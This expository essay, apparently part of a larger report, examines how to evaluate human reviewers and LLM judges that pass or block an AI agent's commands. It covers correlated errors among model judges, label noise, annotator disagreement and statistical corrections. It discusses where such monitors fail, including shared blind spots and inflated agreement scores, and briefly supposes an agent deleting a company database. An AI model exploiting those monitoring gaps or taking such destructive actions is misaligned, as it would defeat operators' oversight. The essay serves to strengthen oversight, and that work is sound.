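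Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much this weakens a panel by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on a benchmark with definite answers, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges.

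Adding more LLM judges to a panel helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models to estimate how people's answers to similar questions divide. On three sets of questions, the panel did only as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human answers. They estimate that adding any number of similar models would not raise this above 4 human answers. At most 11% of the panel's error was a constant bias, which an operator could remove by subtracting a fixed amount, and the rest varied from question to question.

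Current model judges also tend to share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the errors that a decision model called Jev made most confidently. Three ordinary model judges repeated Jev's answer in 96% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. The study counted any disagreement with a human label as an error, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. Some of the shared errors may therefore be cases where the label was wrong, but this can't explain the results from questions with definite answers.

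### What a second check adds

Operators often want a second check from a different company, but making each check more accurate may matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checks both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two checks accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each check accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 3.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each check's error rate to 5% lowers the share to 2.0%.

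Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, partly through small classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The researchers also tested how many shared errors they could find by looking for contradictions. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them, which we can tell without an answer key. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself, so the search misses its errors. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions in the models' written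 answers revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. SAGE, the consistency test in the previous section, can't detect consistent errors either.

Different models still get different questions right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) weighted 15 models' forecasts instead of counting them equally, and the weighted forecast was more accurate than any single model's on 94 new questions. However, Douven needed 160 earlier questions with known outcomes to set the weights, and an operator would also need known answers to identify the best single model.

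### How independent people are

People's errors are not fully independent either, because reviewers often share training, guidelines and habits. In the fingerprint study, a second examiner would repeat about 19% of missed matches, roughly twice the rate expected if errors were independent. This implies an error correlation of about 0.11, at which nine examiners would be equivalent to between four and five independent ones. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about half that number, though on a very different task.

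Kohli also simulated panels of ten people and found that a panel was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. But this comparison favours people, because the annotators' majority view was the answer key, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. The simulation also drew answers at random from the whole pool, which ignores lasting similarities between particular people.

The difference seems larger in forecasting, though the figures for models and people may not be comparable. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites earlier work that found 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unexpected event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction, and two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly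 correlated errors.

Spiro also compared average biases in five subject areas and found that human forecasters working before ChatGPT's release leaned in much the same directions as the models. Five areas are too few to be sure, but models may well learn biases from text that people wrote. Adding a person to a panel of models would not correct a bias that people and models share.

### The case for removing noise anyway

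The machine in the example had a larger error than the nine people because of its large bias. If it had the person's bias of 0.5 and kept its own noise of 0.2, its mean squared error would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, less than half of the nine people's 0.69. Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and squared noise, so reducing noise without changing bias always lowers it. An organisation could improve its scores this way without knowing any of the right answers.

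Long before language models existed, psychologists found evidence that consistent rules are useful. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty comparisons between clinicians and simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies.

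Many of those formulas had an advantage because researchers had fitted them to real outcomes. Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) removed that advantage. Twenty-nine clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements rather than to the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas' predictions correlated with the diagnoses at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians' own judgements.

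Robyn Dawes collected five comparisons of this kind in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), and in all five a model of the judge predicted more accurately than the judge. In one, the correlation between predicted and actual student grades rose from 0.33 to 0.50. Even formulas with random weights did at least as well as the judges, provided each input counted in the right direction. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's meta-analysis, *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008), covered 249 tasks and found that replacing judges with models of themselves usually improved accuracy.

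An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 shows when the copy wins. Accuracy here means correlation with the outcome:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

copy's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best simple formula predicts the outcome, Rₛ is how well the copy predicts the judge's decisions, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between the copy's errors in predicting the judge's decisions and the best formula's errors in predicting the outcome. C is high when the judge departs from the copy's formula for good reasons.

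Suppose G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.8. The copy's accuracy is then 0.48. If the judge's departures from the copy are pure noise, C is zero and the judge's accuracy is 0.38. If C is 0.2, the judge matches the copy at 0.48, and if C is higher, the judge is more accurate than the copy.

In most of these studies, the judges worked from a few scores that the formula also had. But a reviewer of AI commands may notice something that no rule covers. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. If dangerous commands are usually unusual ones, a copy of a reviewer's normal habits could miss the cases that matter most.

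Correlation also doesn't measure constant bias, which can change what a check with a fixed threshold blocks. A model judge is usually not a copy of the reviewers it replaces and may have a larger bias than theirs, so the studies of Goldberg and Dawes do not show that it will be more accurate.

Removing noise can even make pass-or-block verdicts worse. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of runs for one command and 60% for another, so its average error rate is 35%. A majority vote over many runs will almost always be right about the first command and wrong about the second, which raises the average error rate to about 50%. If the check instead reported the share of runs that voted to block, its mean squared error would fall from 0.35 to about 0.19, as the equation predicts. But a gate has to turn that share into a verdict. Majority votes did help in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, so the gains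 on cases like the first command must have outweighed the losses on cases like the second.

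## When reviewers disagree and neither is wrong

According to step 2 of the argument, a gold standard must be consistent. This makes sense if every case has one right verdict, because when two reviewers differ, at least one of them is wrong. But people also disagree when a rule supports both verdicts, or when they want different rules. A tester who counts these disagreements as errors will make reviewers look worse than they are.

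Some disagreements arise because one person has missed a fact. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the price of a newspaper insert was as low as 5 or 6 cents in the first sentence and as high as $5 in the second. One annotator decided that the second followed from the first and gave the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", apparently having read cents as dollars. At least a month later, all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected that reason.

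Other disagreements come from a vague criterion. Suppose reviewers have a policy of blocking destructive commands, and an AI agent tries to delete a folder of temporary files that it made an hour ago. A reviewer who thinks "destructive" covers any deletion will block the command, while one who thinks it covers only the loss of something valuable will approve it. Both have followed the policy, and whoever wrote it could end the disagreement by adding a sentence that defines "destructive".

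Adding a sentence to the reviewers' instructions won't resolve a difference in values. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of eight countries in which people everywhere saw support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful, but differed strongly over sexually explicit language. A company can write a rule about explicit language and make its reviewers follow it, but people who would prefer a different rule aren't making a mistake.

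On some tasks, reviewers often disagree for defensible reasons. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages annotate nearly 3,000 Reddit comments for what they imply about people. The apparent disagreements were often reasonable alternative interpretations rather than noise. Hints are unusually open to interpretation, so such disagreements should be less common when reviewers check a coding agent's commands.

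### Forcing one answer

Most tests of model judges can't separate these cases because they allow only one answer per rater. Researchers call it rating indeterminacy when more than one answer is defensible. Suppose a person and a program would both rate passing and blocking the folder command as reasonable. If the person passes commands when in doubt and the program blocks them, their answers will differ every time, even though their assessments match.

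Forced answers can also hide a real difference. Let q be the share of raters who choose "toxic" for a comment, and β the probability that someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. Then

share who find "toxic" reasonable = q + β(1 − q)

When 100 raters must each choose one label for a comment and 20 choose "toxic", the share who would accept that label depends on β. If β is zero, the share is 20%. If β is 0.3, another 24 raters would have accepted the label and the share is 44%. An operator who removes comments that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced answers are the same in both.

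A 2025 experiment tested how much this matters when choosing a model judge. It covered eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. The researchers asked each model for the single best answer and, separately, for every answer that could reasonably apply. The models settled doubtful cases very differently. On the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across the models.

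The researchers then compared ways of selecting a judge. The usual way is to pick the model whose single answers best match people's. They preferred to compare the share of raters who find each answer reasonable with the share of model runs that do. They scored the selected judges on two practical jobs: making the same allow-or-block decisions as people, and estimating how many outputs have some property. Judges selected in the usual way performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the alternative. On fluency, using one standard measure meant choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On another task, the model selected in the usual way also had the best practical score.

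The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on an assumed value of β. People had given only single answers in the original datasets, so their β was unknown, and the researchers tried a range of values taken from the models. The best single-answer measure did almost as well as the researchers' own measure until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3. The experiment therefore shows that the usual method can select the wrong judge, but not how often it does. Finding out would take little extra work, since one or two hundred cases on which people answer both kinds of question were nearly enough to correct the rest of the data.

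The researchers first recommend asking a better question, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. The definition matters because people can use a middle category inconsistently, as the fingerprint examiners did. Where a better question isn't possible, testers can collect every answer a rater finds reasonable. But a gate still has to pass or block each action, so someone must decide how many reasonable objections are enough to block it.

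### Asking a different group

The answer may also depend on whom the tester hires. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed half the time, so Jha's main analysis keeps only the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was unanimous.

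The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, since people are more likely to be unanimous on easy cases. These reversals make up 2.5% of all 10,461 comparisons, though that share can reach 29.8% depending on how one breaks split votes. In a smaller dataset from MT-Bench, the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

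Despite these reversals, both groups put the six models in the same order, and the same happened in the MT-Bench data. Many of the reversals cancel out in the average. Changing the group still moved a typical model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha calculates a 38% chance that those two would swap places and a 28% chance that at least one of the six would move. With ten evenly spaced models, the chance that at least one would move rises to 86%, and with twenty it would be almost certain. Those projections rest on a pattern that Jha could check only for six models.

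A check on single actions has no such average. Tuning it to experts' labels rather than the crowd's may change its verdict on a particular case.

However, ordinary noise could produce reversals at this rate, so these figures don't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If every annotator in either group independently had an 82% chance of preferring the same answer, two pairs that each agreed internally would choose opposite winners about 9% of the time, ignoring ties. Any two of these annotators would disagree on 30% of cases, less often than the real experts did. Because each comparison had only two experts, the data can't show how often a second pair of experts would have contradicted the first.

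One result does suggest that the groups differ somewhat. Three openly available model judges all agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The crowd's labels may have been less noisy, or the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences in training. Jha leaves the cause open.

### Whether variation is information

If some disagreement is legitimate, a majority vote discards useful information. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Plank reserves "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention, and accepts that some questions have a single answer, such as whether a picture contains a bird. For questions such as whether a comment is toxic, Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's label as well as any combined one.

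*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) adds that annotators with relevant personal experience are scarce on general crowdwork platforms, so majority votes overrule them. If one annotator in ten recognises a slur against their own community and the other nine miss it, the majority vote will label the comment harmless. The one annotator has noticed a fact that the others missed, so that label is worth keeping even if the question has only one right answer.

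Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call much of the same variation noise. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came largely from annotators' stable tendencies, and certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or diverged. The paper interprets this as several coherent readings coexisting. In the terms of *Noise*, it would be stable pattern noise. More statistics can't settle which description is right, because that depends on whether the organisation wanted annotators' own views or wanted them to apply its rule.

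Röttger and colleagues base their framework on the choice between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, as in a survey, and disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule needs work. Röttger and colleagues argue that datasets built without making this choice neither record a range of beliefs properly nor reflect one belief applied consistently.

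To show the difference, they gave 200 Twitter posts to 60 annotators in three groups of 20.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

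Reviewers given the short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal opinions. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people with a brief rule fall back on their own views. If reviewers disagree when applying a one-line policy, their disagreement tells an operator little about the reviewers themselves. The NeurIPS committees that flagged different papers for ethics review may also have fallen back on their own views.

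Detailed guidelines made the annotators consistent, but people can apply a bad rule consistently too. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the rule down, because outsiders can then read it and object. They also accept that no guidelines cover every case, so annotators always have to use some personal judgement.

Statistical models can partly separate carelessness from real differences. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that estimates each annotator's competence and looks for groups that consistently give different answers. It discounts spam while allowing each group its own right answer. But *Who and What?* (2026) found that much of the variation may come from how individuals react to particular items, more than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. A model that looks for differences between known groups would miss much of this variation.

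### The deleted database

The disagreements above concern offensive comments and chatbot answers, and the same reasoning doesn't seem to apply to the worst things an agent can do. Whether a command deleted the company's database is a matter of fact, and a reviewer who approved it because it looked harmless was wrong. Whether the deletion was acceptable can still depend on interpretation, for example if the user had asked the agent to "clear out the old records", but the reviewer can usually settle that by asking the user.

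Calling disagreement legitimate can also excuse careless work. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the testers who approved clearly dangerous commands had probably not read them properly, but someone who treated every label as a considered judgment would conclude that most people find such commands acceptable. A manager could similarly call disagreement among reviewers a diversity of perspectives and never check whether they are doing their job.

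*VariErr NLI* gives some support to the worry that disagreement can hide errors. The researchers chose 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and four annotators gave 878 different labels across them. When the annotators reviewed their reasons, they withdrew every reason they had given for 129 of the labels, or 15%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that variation often conceals errors, although for each of the other labels at least one annotator stood by a reason they had given.

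### A practical test

An operator can separate much of the noise from real differences by checking whether each reviewer judges a disputed case the same way later and whether the reviewers still disagree after discussing the evidence.

For the first, the operator shows the reviewer the case again after several weeks, mixed in with other work and without the earlier answer. A reviewer who now gives the opposite verdict had no settled view, unless they find both answers reasonable and had to choose one. In that case, they may switch without having made a mistake. Asking for every acceptable answer both times avoids this problem.

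A repeated answer is weaker evidence because people can repeat errors, as the fingerprint examiners sometimes did. So the test also needs discussion, so that a colleague can point out what the reviewer overlooked.

The procedure in *VariErr NLI* combines the two. Annotators wrote a reason for each label, and at least a month later each judged everyone's reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They rejected 11% of their own reasons. Removing those raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the reasons that at least two of the three other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some of that second increase is automatic, because removing unpopular answers makes the rest look more alike. Even so, items still had an average of 1.28 labels, down from 1.76.

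*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) also found that much disagreement remains after discussion. Chen and Zhang distinguished cases where individuals felt unsure from cases where people were sure of different answers. They had a group discuss the 10% of cases with the most disagreement and write new guidelines. This reduced disagreement by 22% when people rated how similar two words are, but by only 11% when they rated comments for toxicity. They used a simple form of discussion and think a more tailored one might do better.

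Adding context to the most ambiguous tenth of cases reduced ambiguity by 21% for the word pairs and 26% for the comments. Adding it to every case increased disagreement by 2% and 4% respectively, perhaps because some people became surer of opposite answers. An operator should therefore find out whether reviewers are unsure about a case or disagree about it before choosing a remedy.

Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons, as in Sibony's example of colleagues who move towards the boss's forecast. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) raises the same concern about annotators who start from an AI system's suggestions. Higher agreement may mean less arbitrary variation or the loss of differences that mattered. Reviewers should write down their verdicts and reasons first, exchange them anonymously, and decide again on their own. If a reviewer changes a verdict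 but can't name the fact or argument that changed it, the operator should suspect conformity.

If a disagreement passes both parts of the test, the operator can rewrite the rule to cover the case and give it to new reviewers. If they agree on what it requires, the old wording was the problem. Reviewers who understand the new rule and still object to it disagree about values with whoever wrote it, and more reviewing won't resolve that.

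Each annotator in *VariErr NLI* spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly five minutes per item. Four people would therefore need a combined 20 minutes or so for each case. That is practical for a few hundred cases in a test set, but not for every command that an agent proposes.

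## How noisy human labels distort the score of an automated check

Few testers can discuss every case at that length, so most treat one reviewer's verdict, or a quick vote, as the right answer. Some of those answers are wrong, which lowers the score of an automated check that gets those cases right. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, noted that a computer's diagnoses look less accurate than they are when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. A check can also score too high if it makes the same mistakes as the reviewer.

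### How often two judges agree

Assume that every case has one right verdict, pass or block. One judge is right with probability a and another with probability b, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake on a case says nothing about whether the other is also wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong verdict to give:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

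If two reviewers are each right 80% of the time, they are both right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. The table compares one such reviewer with four other judges.

| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A second reviewer | 80% | 68% |
| A good check | 90% | 74% |
| A perfect check | 100% | 80% |
| A check that copies the reviewer's every error | 80% | 100% |

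The first three checks are in the right order, but the gaps between them are too small because each percentage point of real accuracy adds only 0.6 points of agreement. The copying check, whose errors are not independent of the reviewer's, is wrong on a fifth of cases but scores 20 points higher on agreement than the perfect check. A developer who selected for the highest agreement would pick the copying check over the perfect one.

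### The supposed human ceiling

An automated check can agree with human reviewers more often than they agree with each other. In the table, the two reviewers agree on 68% of cases, but the good check agrees with each of them on 74%. When errors are independent, the highest score a check can reach is the accuracy of the reference labels, which is 80% here. Researchers have often mistaken agreement between people for this limit. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, was that agreement between people approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

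Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the idea that agreement between human annotators limits how well a machine can score. They quoted six papers that stated the idea, but neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established it. They also found 20 systems that had scored higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. Some of those comparisons are loose because they use different measures for system performance and human agreement.

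Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided that problem by simulating the annotators and using the same measures throughout. They trained a simple model on 1,000 cases, half labelled by each of two simulated annotators whose labels were partly random. On 100 new cases, the model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. The model scored higher because it always gave the likelier label, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one by chance. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they imitated for much the same reason. In the simulation, the model's kappa fell below the annotators' kappa with each other only when the model was missing too much of the information they used.

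Researchers still use low agreement between people to excuse a judge's errors. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model judge labelled whether chatbots kept, modified, replaced or abandoned a claim after a user disagreed. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was 0.54. The paper takes this as a sign that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) makes a similar argument from a kappa of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and a judge. But if the judge's errors and people's errors are independent, equal agreement means that the judge is wrong about as often as a person, and a better judge may well be possible. The second paper's comparison covers only 30 cases, so each kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.3 either way.

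A tester can separate an automated judge's errors from human noise by choosing cases on which people rarely differ. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models as judges of answers to trivia questions, where individual people's marks matched the human majority 98.5% of the time. Even the best judges' scores for some systems differed from the human scores by up to 5 points, and human noise can explain little of that gap. However, results on easy questions are weak evidence of how a judge handles hard ones.

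*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to use agreement to set limits on accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Reviewers' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their rate of agreement, provided that one reviewer being right never makes another less likely to be right. Reviewers who agree 68% of the time can therefore be at most about 82% accurate on average. A program is at least as accurate as its rate of agreement with the reviewers' combined verdict, provided that when that verdict is wrong, the program is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. If the program's minimum accuracy is higher than the reviewers' maximum, the program is more accurate than the average reviewer.

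On a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, the minimum for one program was 91.9% and the maximum for people was about 90%. But a program that copies human errors breaks the second condition. Xu and colleagues confirmed that both conditions held in two tests with known answers, in which people and programs named the most common colour or shape in a picture. Those programs trained on computer-generated pictures, so they had little opportunity to learn human mistakes, far less than programs that learn from human labels.

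### When dangerous actions are rare

Noisy human labels distort an automated check's score more when bad cases are rare. In this example, an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. The reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones.

| | Reviewers flag | Reviewers pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
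| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

A perfect check flags exactly the 100 dangerous actions. The reviewers flagged 80 of those 100, so a tester who treats them as the gold standard would calculate the check's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) as 80%. The tester would calculate its recall (the share of bad cases it catches) as 80 out of the 278 actions the reviewers flagged, or about 29%, and would report a 71% miss rate even though the check missed no dangerous actions.

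Most of this distortion comes from the reviewers' false alarms, because they outnumber the dangerous actions. If reviewers wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless actions instead of 2%, the perfect check's recall would appear to be about 80%. Even at the 2% rate, it would appear to be 98% if half of all actions were dangerous. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found that the size of the distortion in medicine also varies with how common the disease is and how well the experts agree.

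Recall measured this way also hardly distinguishes a perfect check from a fallible person. A second reviewer with the same error rates and independent errors would also flag about 278 actions, but the first reviewer would have flagged only 68 of them. The second reviewer's measured recall would be 24%, 5 percentage points below the perfect check's.

Mistakes of this kind have led researchers to reject good tests. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) describes a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Compared with the gold standard, which was to grow the bacteria from a patient's samples, the blood test seemed to clear only 73% of uninfected patients, and researchers discarded it. Lim and colleagues analysed data on 320 patients in Thailand with statistical methods like those described below. They estimated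 that the gold standard had found only about 62% of infections and that the blood test cleared about 95% of uninfected patients. Many of its apparent false alarms were infections that the gold standard had missed.

### Correcting for known error rates

A tester who knows how often the reviewers err can undo the distortion with algebra. Let x be the share of actions passed by the check that are really dangerous. The reviewers flag 80% of those and 2% of the others, so among all the actions that the check passed they should flag

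0.80x + 0.02(1 − x)

In the example, the reviewers flagged 2% (198) of the 9,900 actions that the perfect check passed. The only solution is x = 0, so the tester correctly concludes that the check missed nothing. The study of AI-written patches used a simpler correction of this kind.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general version of this calculation for model judges. It requires human error rates to be known accurately and errors to be independent. If the tester thought reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions when the true rate was 2%, the same calculation would give x = 1.27%. The perfect check would seem to have missed about 125 dangerous actions, more than the agent took in total.

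### Votes and adjudication

Using more reviewers is the simplest way to improve the reference. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. The gain is larger when dangerous actions are rare. In the example, a majority of three would catch about 90 of the 100 dangerous actions and wrongly flag about 12 harmless ones, which would raise the perfect check's apparent recall from 29% to 88%.

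A majority vote doesn't remove errors that reviewers share, and neither does averaging. Suppose half of each reviewer's false alarms fall on the same 99 harmless actions, perhaps because those commands look alarming. A majority vote will then flag all 99. With three reviewers, the perfect check's measured recall is about 47%, and adding more reviewers can't raise it much above 50%.

Adjudication has the same weakness if it starts only when reviewers disagree. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time and err independently are both wrong on 4% of cases, and those cases never reach a senior colleague. Even if the senior colleague is always right, the final labels are 96% accurate. If the reviewers make the same mistakes more often, more errors go unnoticed.

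Some testers save effort by asking for a further opinion only when the check and the original reviewer disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. The good check in the first table agrees with the reviewer on 74% of cases, including 2% where both are wrong. A perfect adjudicator then sides with the check on another 18%, so the tester measures the check's accuracy as 92% when it is actually 90%. If the reviewer had also made all of the check's mistakes, the check would appear to be 100% accurate. To detect these shared mistakes, the adjudicator also needs to see a random sample of the cases on which the check and the reviewer agreed.

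### Estimating error rates without the answers

It may seem impossible to measure anyone's accuracy without knowing the right answers, but three judges with independent errors make it possible. The agreement formula can be rearranged as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The quantity 2a − 1 is 0 for a judge who flips a coin and 1 for a perfect judge, so we can call it the judge's skill. Take two reviewers and a check. The tester observes that the reviewers agree with each other on 68% of cases and that the check agrees with each of them on 74%. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.36 for the two reviewers and 0.48 for the check with either reviewer. Multiplying the two figures that involve the check and dividing by the third leaves the square of the check's skill:

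0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64

The check's skill is 0.8, which gives the correct accuracy of 90%. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which every judge is usually wrong, so the tester has to assume the judges do better than chance.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general method, developed for errors in patients' records. It allows more than two possible answers and gives each judge separate error rates for each kind of case. The tester starts with a provisional answer to every case, such as the majority verdict, and scores each judge against those answers. The tester then recalculates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the figures settle.

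The same principle applies in an example from Lim and colleagues, in which three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung's lining in 1,692 asbestos workers. With radiologist A as the gold standard, B and C seemed to find 52% and 60% of the cases. An analysis of all three radiologists' readings raised those figures to 63% and 74%, because it estimated that A had found only about 75% of the cases. But all three may have overlooked the same faint signs, in which case even the corrected figures are too high.

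Hui and Walter found a way to estimate error rates with only two judges, provided that both assess two populations with different shares of bad cases. Each population yields a two-by-two table of the judges' results, which contains three independent numbers. Two tables give six numbers, enough to calculate six unknowns: each judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate, and the share of bad cases in each population.

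Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from a US school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that about 3% of the people in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These miss rates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The match is a little surprising because the method assumes that the two tests make independent errors. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of theirs were skin tests.

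An operator could apply the method to a reviewer and an automated check, using ordinary agent sessions as one population and deliberately risky sessions as the other. But the method assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both populations. That is doubtful for people, who miss more bad cases when these are rare, and for model judges too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agents' actions that it reads, so a tester can't assume that error rates measured on one agent apply to another.

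### Judges with bounded error rates

Many companies have a few human labels and a much larger number of verdicts from a model judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, present a method for estimating an AI system's failure rate from both. If the system fails on a share θ of cases, and the judge catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

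share of cases the judge flags = f + (s − f)θ

Estimates of s and f from the human-labelled cases are unreliable when there are few labels. Shen and colleagues use the labelled cases to calculate a plausible range for each rate. They then find the values of θ, s and f that best fit all the data while keeping s and f within those ranges. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. The reduction was up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately.

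Ranges that are too narrow can exclude the true rates and bias the result, while very wide ranges help little. The range for false alarms matters most when failures are rare. If 1% of cases are failures, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the assumed catch rate.

The method corrects the model judge's errors but not the reviewers', because it treats the human labels as the truth. If the reviewers in the example supplied the labels, the estimated share of dangerous actions would approach 2.78% as they labeled more actions, instead of the true 1%.

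### Why shared errors defeat these methods

When nobody knows the right answers, the only evidence of the judges' accuracy is how their verdicts match. Two judges may agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake, and their verdicts look the same in either case. A method that assumes independent errors therefore counts much of the agreement caused by shared mistakes as accuracy.

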